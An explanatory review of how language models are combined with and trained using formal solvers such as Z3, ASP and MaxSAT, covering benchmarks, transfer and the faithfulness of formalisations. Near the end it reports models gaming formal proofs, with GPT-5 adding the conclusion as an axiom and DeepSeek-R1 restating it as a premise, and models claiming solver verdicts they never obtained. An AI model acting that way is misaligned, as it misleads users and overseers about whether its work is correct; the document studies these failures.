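# Training language models with formal solvers, and whether what they learn transfers to new constraint problems

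## Solvers, language models and the ways to connect them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can translate a problem from ordinary language into a program or a set of formulas. A formal solver is a program that takes formulas and searches for values that make all of them true. For some years, people have had the model write the formulas and the solver do the search. Since 2025, researchers have also used solvers while training the model, to supply practice problems, remove bad examples and score the model's attempts. It is less clear whether a model that has practised on one sort of puzzle does better on larger puzzles, on unfamiliar ones, with a different solver, or with no solver.

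### Constraint problems, SAT and SMT

A constraint problem asks for values of some unknowns that satisfy every stated condition. Sudoku and school timetabling are examples. A smaller one is to seat Ann, Bob and Cy in chairs 1 to 3, numbered from left to right, with one person to a chair, Ann somewhere to the left of Bob, and Cy not in chair 1. Two of the six possible seatings meet these conditions. Ann takes chair 1 in both, and Bob and Cy take the other two chairs in either order.

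SAT (Boolean satisfiability) is the simplest version, in which every unknown is either true or false. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) give the usual definitions in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The seating plan needs nine variables, one for each pairing of a person with a chair.

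A SAT solver alternates between forced steps and guesses. For example, Cy cannot be in chair 1, and neither can Bob, who needs Ann on the left. The clause saying that somebody must take chair 1 has three literals, and two are now false, so the third, "Ann in chair 1", must be true. This forced step is called unit propagation. When nothing more follows, the solver guesses. If it guesses that Bob is in chair 2, propagation puts Cy in chair 3. On harder problems, many guesses lead to contradictions. The solver then works out which guesses caused the contradiction, adds a clause that rules out that combination, and backtracks.

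Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) adds integers, reals, arrays and other theories to this true/false core. The choice of theory can change whether a problem has a solution. In an example from *A Dumb Introduction to z3* (Sibahi, 2025), the equations x + y = 17 and y = 2x have no solution in the integers, because 3x would have to equal 17, but x = 17/3 works in the reals.

Z3 is a widely used open-source SMT solver from Microsoft Research, used for tasks such as program verification and checking network configurations. In *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues explain how Z3's parts cooperate on the formula (x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0. The SAT part treats each inequality only as a true/false variable, so it may set both x > 0 and y > 0 to true. The arithmetic part finds that this contradicts x + y < 0 and returns a clause that forbids the combination. The search then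 tries x > 0 with y ≤ 0, which can satisfy the formula.

Most SMT solvers accept a common standard language, SMT-LIB. Here is the seating plan in it, with the solver's responses as comments after the semicolons:

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_LIA)          ; linear arithmetic on integers
(declare-const ann Int)
(declare-const bob Int)
(declare-const cy Int)
(assert (and (<= 1 ann) (<= ann 3)))
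(assert (and (<= 1 bob) (<= bob 3)))
(assert (and (<= 1 cy) (<= cy 3)))
(assert (distinct ann bob cy))
(assert (< ann bob))
(assert (not (= cy 1)))
(check-sat)                 ; sat
(get-value (ann bob cy))    ; ((ann 1) (bob 2) (cy 3))
```

A solver could equally well return the other seating. The script does not describe how to search. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) contrasts a Z3 program, which states the clues as constraints, with a plain Python program, which has to go through the possible assignments itself. "Formalisation" refers both to translating a problem into a solver's language and to the resulting program.

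*The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines three possible verdicts for the command `check-sat`. `sat` means that the solver has found a solution, and `unsat` means that it has established that none exists. `unknown` means that the search was inconclusive, perhaps because time ran out or because the solver's methods are incomplete for that class of formula, and it is not evidence for or against a solution existing.

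### Proof by refutation

A solver that finds solutions can also prove consequences. Barrett and colleagues state that a formula is valid in a theory, meaning that it holds in every case, exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. To show that the seating conditions force Ann into chair 1, one adds the condition that she is not in chair 1 and uses the solver to check that no seating satisfies them all.

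```
(push 1)                    ; open a temporary scope
(assert (not (= ann 1)))
(check-sat)                 ; unsat
(pop 1)                     ; discard the added claim
```

No seating satisfies the conditions with Ann elsewhere, so Ann must sit in chair 1. The same test shows that "Bob sits in chair 2" does not follow from the conditions. With its negation added, the solver returns sat and a seating with Bob in chair 3, which is a counterexample.

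To prove with a solver that two functions always agree, one has to assert that their results differ and get unsat. It is easy to assert that the results are equal instead, but getting sat then shows only that the functions agree for some inputs. For example, lecture slides from the University of Washington compare a function that returns a + b with one that returns a × b. Asserting that the two results are equal gives sat, with a = 2 and b = 2.

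Refutation can appear to prove anything if the premises contradict each other. Suppose a careless translation of the seating plan adds "Bob sits in chair 1". No seating then satisfies the premises, and adding another formula cannot change that. The test would "prove" both that Cy sits in chair 2 and that Cy sits in chair 3. The premises therefore need their own `check-sat`, and an unsat result counts as a proof only if the premises alone return sat. An example script in the SMT-LIB standard runs both checks. With x > y and y > z as premises, adding z > x gives unsat, and removing it gives sat. Checking the premises detects only contradictions. A script that mistakenly put Ann to the right of Bob would also return sat, but it would not be faithful, meaning that it would encode a different problem from the one in the text.

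### Why the two tools complement each other

Solvers are very good at search. According to Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. The difficulty is in stating the problem formally. Almost no one can write the constraints that define a "fair" timetable, even though almost anyone can describe one in words. Language models, by contrast, handle loosely worded descriptions well but make mistakes in long chains of exact steps.

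Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, measured this on problems that need no guessing. Each problem lists rules and facts in the logic programming language Prolog and asks whether a statement follows. The best of eight models from spring 2026, GPT-5.5, was right 67% of the time when the proof was 20 steps deep, where a coin flip would score 50%, and most of the models were near chance beyond depth 10. A Prolog interpreter solves the largest of these problems in half a second. Deeper problems also had longer texts, so the researchers tested four open models with the length held fixed, and depth still lowered accuracy. Newer models probably stay accurate at greater depths, but the decline with size matters more here than the exact depth at which models fail.

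The decline also appears on problems that are easy for an algorithm. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2-SAT, where no clause has more than two literals and a fast algorithm can solve every problem. On one family of unsatisfiable formulas, GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave the right verdict 92% of the time with five clauses and 40% with a hundred.

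Connecting a language model to a solver can reduce how sharply accuracy falls as puzzles grow. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house with which pet, drink and so on. On its own, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 98% of the smallest puzzles and none of the largest in the standard set, which have at least ten billion candidate grids. When it translated the clues for a solver and could revise the translation after feedback, it solved 97% of the smallest and 52% of the largest. The comparison may overstate the solver's benefit somewhat, because a cap of 4,096 output tokens per call may have cut the unaided model's reasoning short. The solver's search is exact, so the remaining failures on the largest puzzles must come mostly from the translation, which is the part that training might improve.

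### Three ways to train a model further

The methods in this field all start from a base model, the model before the training under study, and adjust its internal parameters.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on problems paired with good responses, making those responses more likely. For a problem x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂, …, training raises the sum over t of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the problem and the tokens before it. The model learns to imitate the layout of the responses as well as their content.

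Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same problem, one better than the other. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate model to predict scores. A solver can determine which response is better, for instance by running both when they are programs.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a problem, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common form. It samples several attempts at one problem and gives each an advantage equal to its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all attempts score the same, every advantage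 is zero and the group provides no training signal. Problems that are far too hard or far too easy for the model are therefore of little use.

### Where a solver can enter

A solver can be used with a language model at four points, three of them during training. The system in *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) uses one at all four.

A solver can make examples. A generator writes random seating conditions, and the solver finds the answer. A second call can test whether that answer is the only one by forbidding it and checking whether the solver returns unsat. Sun and Meel built 1,399 examples from templates for 16 kinds of task, each with a solver program that computes or checks the answer.

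A solver can filter training examples produced elsewhere. When another model has formalised puzzles with known answers, the solver runs each formalisation, and the pipeline discards those that crash or give the wrong result. *SAT-RL* filters out problems on which the solver timed out.

A solver can score attempts during reinforcement learning. An outcome reward rates the final answer or program. *SAT-RL* includes an equivalence check in this reward, which tests whether the model's formula has exactly the same solutions as a reference formula. A step reward rates single deductions, such as "Ann sits in chair 1", which a solver can confirm by refutation long before the puzzle is complete. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver to guide step supervision on zebra puzzles.

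Finally, the solver can answer queries at run time. The model writes a formalisation, the solver runs it, and the model continues using the result. This needs no further training, but any benefit is lost when the solver is removed. The other three uses change the model's parameters, so their effects can remain without the solver. If a trained model is tested with a solver attached, its score reflects both kinds of effect, and only comparison runs can separate them.

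### Four kinds of transfer

Test problems are in-domain if the model was trained on problems of the same kind, and out-of-domain otherwise. This distinction is too coarse for solver-based training, because the problem size, the formal language and the presence of the solver can also change between training and testing. The table starts with a model trained on small seating plans with Z3 and changes one thing at a time.

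| Kind of transfer | Example of a test | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Larger instances | Thirty guests and thirty chairs | The same formalisation, longer and still free of slips |
| New kinds of problem | An examination timetable | Finding the unknowns and constraints in an unfamiliar text |
| Another solver or formal language | The three guests, in the modelling language MiniZinc | A grasp of the problem that does not depend on SMT-LIB |
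| Reasoning without a solver | The three guests, worked out in words | The search itself |

A model that uses a solver has little more to write for a larger instance. Thirty guests need thirty declarations and the same `distinct` line as before. Without a solver, the model has to search the possible seatings itself, and their number grows from 6 for three guests to about 2.7 × 10³² for thirty. Earlier work cited by Es-sebbani and colleagues found that models extrapolate only to a limited extent to larger satisfiability problems.

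A model that solves the problem with thirty guests may still fail on a timetable. It could have memorised a template, one distinct integer per person, which does not help when an examination needs a room, a time and no clash for any student. Transfer also depends on how different the new problems are from the training problems. Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5-9B on yes-or-no logic puzzles, and its accuracy on a varied set of other puzzles rose from 33.9% to 59.9%. A comparison run with access to tools but no incentive to use solvers reached 47.9%, so about half of the gain did not depend on the solver-specific part of the training. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics, accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 88.3%, though the base model had little room to improve.

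A model that can formalise new problems in one language may do worse in another. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3-Codex write programs for 100 combinatorial problems in two languages. It solved 70% of the instances through a Python interface and 52% through MiniZinc. Both used the same solver, so the difference has to come from how the model wrote the programs.

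Reasoning without a solver is furthest from what the training rewards. A model that uses Z3 for every search practices reading clues and declaring variables, but gets hardly any practice in trying a case, finding a contradiction and backtracking. It might lose some of that ability while its scores with the solver rise. Learning to read clues carefully could still improve its reasoning without a solver, and so could step rewards, which apply to deductions the model makes in its own words. Finding out which effect is larger requires testing the model without the solver before and after training.

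## Using a solver at run time, without extra training

A model can use a solver at run time without extra training if it already knows the solver's language or can learn it from the prompt. Any solver-based training has to beat this baseline.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose the text describes the seating plan and asks which chair Ann takes. The model first identifies the unknowns, the conditions and the question, then chooses variables. If it uses one integer per person for the chair number, "Ann is to the left of Bob" is a single inequality. With the nine true/false variables of the SAT version, the same condition takes three clauses, one for each pair of chairs that would put Ann on Bob's right.

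Next, the model writes the constraints. Many systems have it write Python that calls the solver, because models have seen far more Python than SMT-LIB:

```python
from z3 import *
ann, bob, cy = Ints("ann bob cy")
s = Solver()
s.add([And(1 <= p, p <= 3) for p in (ann, bob, cy)])
s.add(Distinct(ann, bob, cy))   # one person to a chair
s.add(ann < bob)                # Ann is to the left of Bob
s.add(cy != 1)                  # Cy is not in chair 1
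print(s.check())                # sat
print(s.model())                # one seating that fits
```

A surrounding program runs this code and returns the output to the model, which then repairs the code or answers.

| Outcome | Possible causes | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | Invalid code | Correct the line that the message points to |
| `unsat` | A wrong constraint, or a problem with no solution | Compare each constraint with the text |
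| `sat`, several solutions | A missing constraint, or a question that the text leaves open | Look for conditions that the code omits |
| `sat`, one solution | A faithful formalisation, or a formalisation of some other problem | Check the values against the text |
| `unknown` or a timeout | Constraints that are too hard for the solver | Choose other variables or simpler constraints |

The solver prints only one of the two valid seatings. Ann has the same chair in both, but Bob does not, so the text does not support a single answer for Bob. A system should therefore check that no other value is possible before it answers.

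### One-shot translation

Three systems from 2023 established the basic design, in which the model translates the problem once and the solver then solves it. The first, *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), paired each kind of problem with its own formal language and solver, including Z3 for law school admission questions. The prompt contained a description of the language and a few worked examples.

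With GPT-4, accuracy on puzzles about the order of objects rose from 75% when the model reasoned in words to 88% with the solver. On the law school questions, it rose from 35% to 43%. Only 33% of GPT-4's formalisations of those questions ran, and the system fell back on reasoning in words for the others. More than half of its correct answers there must have come from the fallback. On simple deductions about fictional characters, accuracy fell from 99% to 83% with the solver.

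*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model does better by stating constraints for a solver than by writing an ordinary program that computes the answer. On arithmetic problems that involve systems of equations, the model solved 69% with constraints for the Z3 solver and 43% with Python programs. On a general set of school arithmetic problems, the two methods performed about equally well, at 72% and 73%. Many of those problems already describe the calculation in the right order, so a solver has little planning to do.

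The same study separated the solver's contribution from the benefit of writing the constraints down. All the figures below come from one model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002.

| Method | Systems of equations | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 21.0% | 41.2% |
| Reason in words | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Write constraints, then answer at once | 26.6% | 40.7% |
| Write constraints, then reason in words | 54.5% | 48.9% |
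| Write constraints, then run the solver | 69.4% | 68.3% |

On the equations, the full system scored 23 points higher than reasoning in words. About 8 of those points came from writing the constraints first, and the other 15 came from the solver. The 8 points are more interesting for transfer because a model could keep that benefit without a solver.

Ye and colleagues also used the solver's output to make the system abstain if the code crashed, the constraints contradicted each other, or the constraints allowed several solutions. On the equation problems, it answered 90% of the time, and 77% of those answers were correct. The Python programs produced answers 96% of the time, but only 45% of those were correct, because an ordinary program gives no sign that its equations are contradictory or incomplete.

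The third system, *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), translates text into first-order logic, which has variables and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". The model translates each problem ten times, and the system runs a theorem prover called Prover9 on every version, discards those with syntax errors and takes a majority vote. On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated problems, GPT-4 scored 98% with this method, 26 points higher than with a majority vote over ten attempts at reasoning in words. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural English, it scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

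The errors on FOLIO explain why. One problem states that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4's formulas left out two facts a human reader takes for granted, that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book, so the prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge. When GPT-4 reasoned in words instead, it made different mistakes, such as calling a statement false when the premises neither proved nor disproved it. With the prover, GPT-4 gave definite answers less often, but those answers were more reliable.

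### Repair and interactive editing

Many one-shot translations fail because of trivial errors, so later systems return the solver's output to the model and let it try again. *Logic-LM* already did a simple version of this by returning error messages. With this feedback, the share of GPT-3.5's formalisations on FOLIO that ran rose from 67% to 84%, but accuracy among those that ran rose only from 62% to 64%. An error message can show that a formula is invalid, but not whether a valid formula means the same as the text.

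Newer models gain much more from repair. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, tested five models from 2025 on logic grids, unusual Sudoku variants, planning and reasoning with exceptions. The models wrote programs in answer set programming (ASP), a rule-based language with its own solvers. After each run, the model received the solver's output, including any solution, and either revised the program or accepted the result. Average accuracy was 51.3% without a solver, 54.6% with a solver but no revisions, and 78.0% with a solver and revisions.

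Most of the gain came from removing syntax errors. On the grids and Sudoku variants, the four models trained for long reasoning ended up with 360 programs containing syntax errors when they had one attempt, and 18 when they could revise. The number of programs that ran but returned a wrong solution rose slightly, from 117 to 127, probably because some programs that used to crash now ran and revealed a deeper mistake. Models also differed in how well they recognised wrong results. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering.

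*MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025) made the exchange more fine-grained by having the model build a formalisation piece by piece. Through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for letting language models call outside tools, the model can add, replace or delete one item at a time, such as a variable declaration or a constraint. The system checks each edit, applies it if it passes, and otherwise returns an error message to the model. Another tool runs the solver with a time limit and returns a status and any values found. If a user then says that Bob cannot have chair 2 after all, the model adds one constraint and runs the solver again.

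These checks catch invalid syntax and some common programming mistakes, but not an inequality that points the wrong way. To catch such errors, Szeider added a second language model as a reviewer, which is given only the problem, the formalisation and the result. If the solver found a solution, the reviewer checks the values against the problem text. If it returned `unsat`, there are no values to check, so the reviewer looks for constraints in the formalisation that are not in the text. Szeider tried the system on a range of problems but did not run a rigorous benchmark. Later versions also support ASP, according to TU Wien's *Neurosymbolic AI and Solver-LLM Integration* (2025).

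Piecewise editing may not be the best interface for strong models. *ASP-Bench* (2026) compared it with a general tool that runs any Python code. The general tool succeeded in all 30 runs, while the piecewise editor succeeded in 27 and used more tool calls. Thirty runs are too few to be conclusive, but Szeider's later design, *CP-Agent* (2025), also uses general Python execution and puts the guidance about solvers in the prompt.

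### How much the formal language matters

Ishay and Lee also ran their loop with SMT instead of ASP, giving the models no reference material for either language. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Task | SMT | ASP |
|---|---|---|
| Large logic grids | 84.0% | 75.2% |
| Even larger logic grids | 72.2% | 56.2% |
| Sudoku variants | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| Planning with disguised names | 60.6% | 53.2% |
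| Exceptions: does it hold in every case? | 35.8% | 92.9% |
| Exceptions: does it hold in some case? | 35.0% | 84.3% |

Ishay and Lee attribute SMT's lead on the grids to training data, since Python code for Z3 is much more common than ASP. The results for individual models support this and give little reason to think SMT is the better logic for the grids. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 97% of the large grids with SMT and 38% with ASP, while the other four models averaged 80.8% with SMT and 84.5% with ASP. Adding a guide of about 2,600 tokens to common ASP constructs raised Flash's ASP score to 84% and the five-model ASP average to 88.5%. The study did not test a guide to SMT, which might also have helped. An ASP guide more than eight times as long worked less well on average across the grids, Sudoku variants and planning problems, and models given it left out more constraints.

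On reasoning with exceptions, the difference does come from the logic. Here is a small ASP program:

```
bird(tweety).
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

The second line means that X flies if X is a bird and there is no way to derive that X is a penguin. Nothing in the program implies that Tweety is a penguin, so the ASP solver concludes that Tweety flies. With the added fact `penguin(tweety)`, the solver no longer draws that conclusion. This use of "not" is called default negation, and a logic in which new facts can cancel old conclusions is called nonmonotonic.

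SMT is monotonic, meaning that adding a formula can only rule out solutions, so anything that held in all of them still holds. A literal SMT translation of the rule is "if Tweety is a bird and not a penguin, then Tweety flies". Nothing specifies whether Tweety is a penguin, so there is a solution where Tweety is not a penguin and flies, and another where Tweety is a penguin and does not fly. Refutation therefore proves neither "Tweety flies" nor "Tweety does not fly", and the answer is "unknown".

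With SMT, the models answered "unknown" on 94.5% of the problems that ask whether a statement holds in every case, but this was correct for only a third of them. "Unknown" here is one of the benchmark's three possible answers, not the solver's verdict `unknown`, and guessing among the three would score about 33%. A programmer can imitate a default in SMT by adding a formula that says only the listed penguins are penguins. But every default needs such a formula, and each new fact may require rewriting it. The scores suggest that the models rarely added these formulas. The models did better on these problems without a solver, averaging 59.0%.

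### When the solver calls the language model

Some conditions do not fit any formal language. A content policy may ban "hateful" messages, and no set of formulas defines that word. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called Logitext, which reverses the usual arrangement. Z3 handles the document's logical structure, and the system calls a language model to judge the individual conditions.

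In their example, a message counts as disruptive if it addresses a group (C₁), if nationality, race or a similar trait defines that group (C₂), and if the message contains bias (C₃), violence (C₄) or genocide (C₅). Someone marks these clauses in the policy and writes down how they combine:

disruptive = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ (C₃ ∨ C₄ ∨ C₅)

To classify a message, the language model judges each clause separately and the formula gives the verdict. Writing a message to order takes more steps. Suppose a moderator needs a test message that is disruptive but involves neither violence nor genocide:

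1. Z3 looks for truth values that fit the formula and the request. Here C₁, C₂ and C₃ must be true, and C₄ and C₅ false.
2. The language model writes a message to match.
3. The language model then judges the message against each clause.
4. If some clauses come out wrong, the model rewrites the message with those clauses listed.
5. If several rewrites fail, the system forbids this combination of truth values and Z3 proposes another.

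When no combinations remain, the system returns `unsat`. This result is weaker than a solver's usual `unsat`, because the language model may simply have failed to write a suitable message.

The method helps most when the task is to cover every valid combination of clauses, for example to test a moderation filter. GPT-5 on its own missed more than 99% of the combinations that Z3 can list. The gains in classification are less consistent. With GPT-4o, Logitext beat a prompt with a few solved examples on seven of ten legal and general tasks. On one question about which court has jurisdiction, Logitext scored 83% and the prompt scored 76%, but on a question about supply-chain certification, Logitext scored 33% and the prompt scored 72%. When Logitext lost, it was mainly because the model misjudged a single clause, which made the formula's verdict wrong. A model that reads the whole text at once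 can sometimes get the right answer despite misreading part of it.

### Formalising compared with answering directly

As models improve at reasoning, it becomes less clear that using a solver is worth the extra step. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) compared having a model write a plan itself with having it describe the problem in a formal language for a solver. The problems included BlocksWorld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and CoinCollector, where an agent walks through a house to find a coin. The formal languages included PDDL, a standard planning language that lists what each action requires and what it changes, and Python code for the solver Z3. The researchers then added a one-sentence constraint to each problem, such as a limit on the height of the stacks.

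The table gives the percentage of correct plans for 100 BlocksWorld problems, first without and then with the added constraint. The models that formalised the problems had one attempt and could not revise it.

| Model | Plans directly | Writes PDDL | Writes Z3 code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 → 59 | 97 → 60 | 42 → 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 → 54 | 69 → 40 | 2 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 → 48 | 65 → 39 | 4 → 2 |
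| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-thinking | 47 → 8 | 69 → 21 | 0 → 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 → 28 | 16 → 16 | 0 → 1 |

Models usually did better when they planned directly than when they wrote a formalisation for a solver. On CoinCollector, for example, Qwen3-32B found 96% of the plans directly, 45% through PDDL and 29% through Z3. The problems are small, with at most 15 blocks or 11 rooms, so they need little search. A direct planner also needs only one sequence of actions that works, whereas a single wrong precondition can make a whole formalisation fail.

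The very low scores for Z3 are probably due to this set-up as much as to SMT itself. PDDL has actions built in, but in SMT the model has to create a copy of every variable for each time step and state that blocks stay where they are unless something moves them. DeepSeek-R1's score on the problems without added constraints rose from 2% to 28% when it could revise its code after an error. In Ishay and Lee's loop, which also returned the solver's results to the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of a different set of block problems with SMT.

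Formalising held up better in some conditions:

- **Models that do not reason at length.** Without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better by writing PDDL, as the table shows. The older DeepSeek-V3 did not.
- **Constraints added in a second step.** Gemini-3-Flash reached 76% on the constrained problems when it first wrote PDDL for the basic problem, then edited it to include the constraint, and could fix errors. Planning directly gave 59%, though with a single attempt. DeepSeek-R1 gained only 2 points over direct planning in this way, and Qwen3-32B stayed 4 points behind.
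- **Disguised names.** When placeholders such as "object1" and "action3" replaced the familiar words, Qwen3-32B solved 10% of the unconstrained problems directly and 85% through PDDL. DeepSeek-R1 solved 24% and 78%.

The result with disguised names suggests that direct planners rely partly on having seen BlocksWorld before. Familiarity cannot fully explain the result, because every model also wrote better PDDL for the disguised problems than for the ordinary ones. Qwen3-32B went from 16% on the ordinary problems to 85% on the disguised ones. The wording of the disguised descriptions was probably easier to translate into PDDL.

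Results on larger problems were mixed. With 50 blocks and no added constraint, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better through PDDL than by planning directly (48% against 44%), but Gemini-3-Flash still did better by planning directly (97% against 72%). Problem size matters even with a solver, because describing 50 blocks without a mistake is itself difficult.

The solver has a much clearer advantage in a comparison with models from 2026, on problems that require the best solution and not just any valid one. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) used MaxSAT, a version of SAT that can express preferences. Hard clauses must hold, but soft clauses may fail. Each soft clause has a weight, and the solver minimises the total weight of those that fail. Suppose Bob and Cy both want chair 3, with weights 2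 and 1. Of the two valid seatings, one puts Bob in chair 3 and breaks only Cy's wish, for a total weight of 1. The other breaks only Bob's wish, for a total of 2, so the solver returns the first.

The study gave models 300 problems that involved scheduling jobs, finding the largest set of unconnected points in a network (an independent set), or choosing sets that together cover a list of items. An answer counted only if it met every hard constraint and was optimal. The table shows the results for the two strongest models.

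| Method | Model | Independent set | Scheduling | Set cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Write Python without a solver | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 11% | 14% | 46% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 13% | 9% | 45% |
| Plan the encoding, then use MaxSAT | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 56% | 59% | 87% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 51% | 56% | 82% |

Asking the models to reason step by step in words barely helped on the first two kinds of problem, where the best score was 4%. In one example with six jobs, GPT-5.5 scheduled job 1 before job 2, although the problem required the opposite order. With MaxSAT, it found a schedule that missed only one deadline, which no valid schedule could meet. The Python baseline shows that most of the gain comes from the solver and a small part from writing code, although the MaxSAT version also had several chances to fix code that failed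 to run.

The remaining failures came largely from translating the preferences. When GPT-5.5 wrote MaxSAT code without planning first, it solved every independent-set problem without added preferences, but only 4% to 12% of those with them. Planning the variables and constraints before writing code raised the overall scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro on all three kinds of problem, but often lowered the scores of the smaller open models. Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion parameters, fell from 22% to 4% on scheduling, apparently because it could not turn its plan into working code.

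## What a solver's verdict does not guarantee

A solver's verdict applies only to the formulas it receives. The solver has no access to the original text, so if a model formalises the wrong problem, the solver will return a correct verdict on that problem instead of the intended one.

### Four ways to formalise the wrong problem

The table shows four mistakes a model could make with the seating plan. For the second mistake, suppose the text adds the condition "if Ann sits in chair 1, Bob sits in chair 2", which leaves Ann, Bob, Cy as the only valid order.

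| Mistake | What the formalisation does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted premise | Leaves out "Cy is not in chair 1" | The order Cy, Ann, Bob now fits, so Ann no longer has to take chair 1 |
| Reversed implication | Writes the added condition as "if Bob sits in chair 2, Ann sits in chair 1" | The order Ann, Cy, Bob fits again, so Bob no longer has to take chair 2 |
| Contradictory premises | Numbers the chairs with Python's `range(1, 3)`, which stops at 2 | Three people cannot fit in two chairs, so the solver "proves" every claim |
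| Trivial program | States only that Bob sits in chair 2 | The solver "proves" that Bob sits in chair 2, although the original text also allows chair 3 |

An omission can easily go unnoticed. Without the condition on Cy, three orders fit, and two of them are valid seatings, so a solver that returns just one order may well return a valid one.

A separate `check-sat` on the premises reveals the contradiction, and Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, make this step part of their definition of proof. The trivial program passes it, and the refutation test as well:

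```
(declare-const bob Int)
(assert (= bob 2))          ; the claim itself, used as a premise
(check-sat)                 ; sat: the premises are consistent
(assert (not (= bob 2)))
(check-sat)                 ; unsat: the claim "follows"
```

For this reason, *Sequent-Prover* also filters its training examples by whether the formulas reflect the content of the problem.

Strong models make such mistakes. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to formalise 303 logic problems and prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A sound proof needs a rule that connects Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as "the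 United States won the most medals at the last Olympics", which is the conclusion. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, found no proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted both proofs, though GPT-5 reported its answer as uncertain.

How often this happened depended on the set-up. When the models wrote the formalisation and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating, and 94% to 98% of the definite answers were correct. When the models had to finalise the formalisation before starting the proof, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, often after a first attempt at the proof had failed. More than half of these axioms stated the conclusion.

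Omitted and misstated constraints are among the most common errors in optimisation problems. They made up 39% of the errors that *FrontierOR* (2026) recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, more than any other type, although programming errors were more common for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. MiniZinc is a stricter formal language that rejects invalid syntax and mismatched types, but Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot detect a forgotten constraint. Of the answers that GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc programs returned, 12.5% were wrong.

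A model may report a verdict that the solver never gave. In tests on legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found models reporting that a solver had proved or refuted a claim when they had not run the code. Running the code gave neither result. A surrounding program can prevent this by recording the output directly from the solver.

### Why no general test of faithfulness exists

An equivalence check can show whether a formalisation is faithful if a correct reference formula exists. Generated puzzles often have one, because the generator starts from formulas and turns them into text. Most other texts have no reference formula, so a test would have to compare a formula with a sentence. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) explains that a sentence cannot be tested by running it, as a program can.

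A sentence may also have more than one reasonable meaning. In one calendar problem, Frank does not want to meet after 9:30. This could mean that the meeting must start by 9:30 or that it must end by then, and a half-hour meeting at 9:30 satisfies only the first reading. A solver can show that the formulas for the two readings differ, but it cannot determine which reading Frank meant.

Researchers therefore use indirect evidence, most simply whether the program runs and gives the right answer. As is common, *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) reports both the share of programs that run and the accuracy of those that do, which separates invalid code from code that encodes the wrong problem. But a wrong formalisation can still give a right answer, as in the seating plan without the condition on Cy.

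Another approach is to have the model formalise the same text several times and compare the results. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does this for medical-device software. Disagreement between the results can also reveal that a requirement is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence that the formalisation is correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

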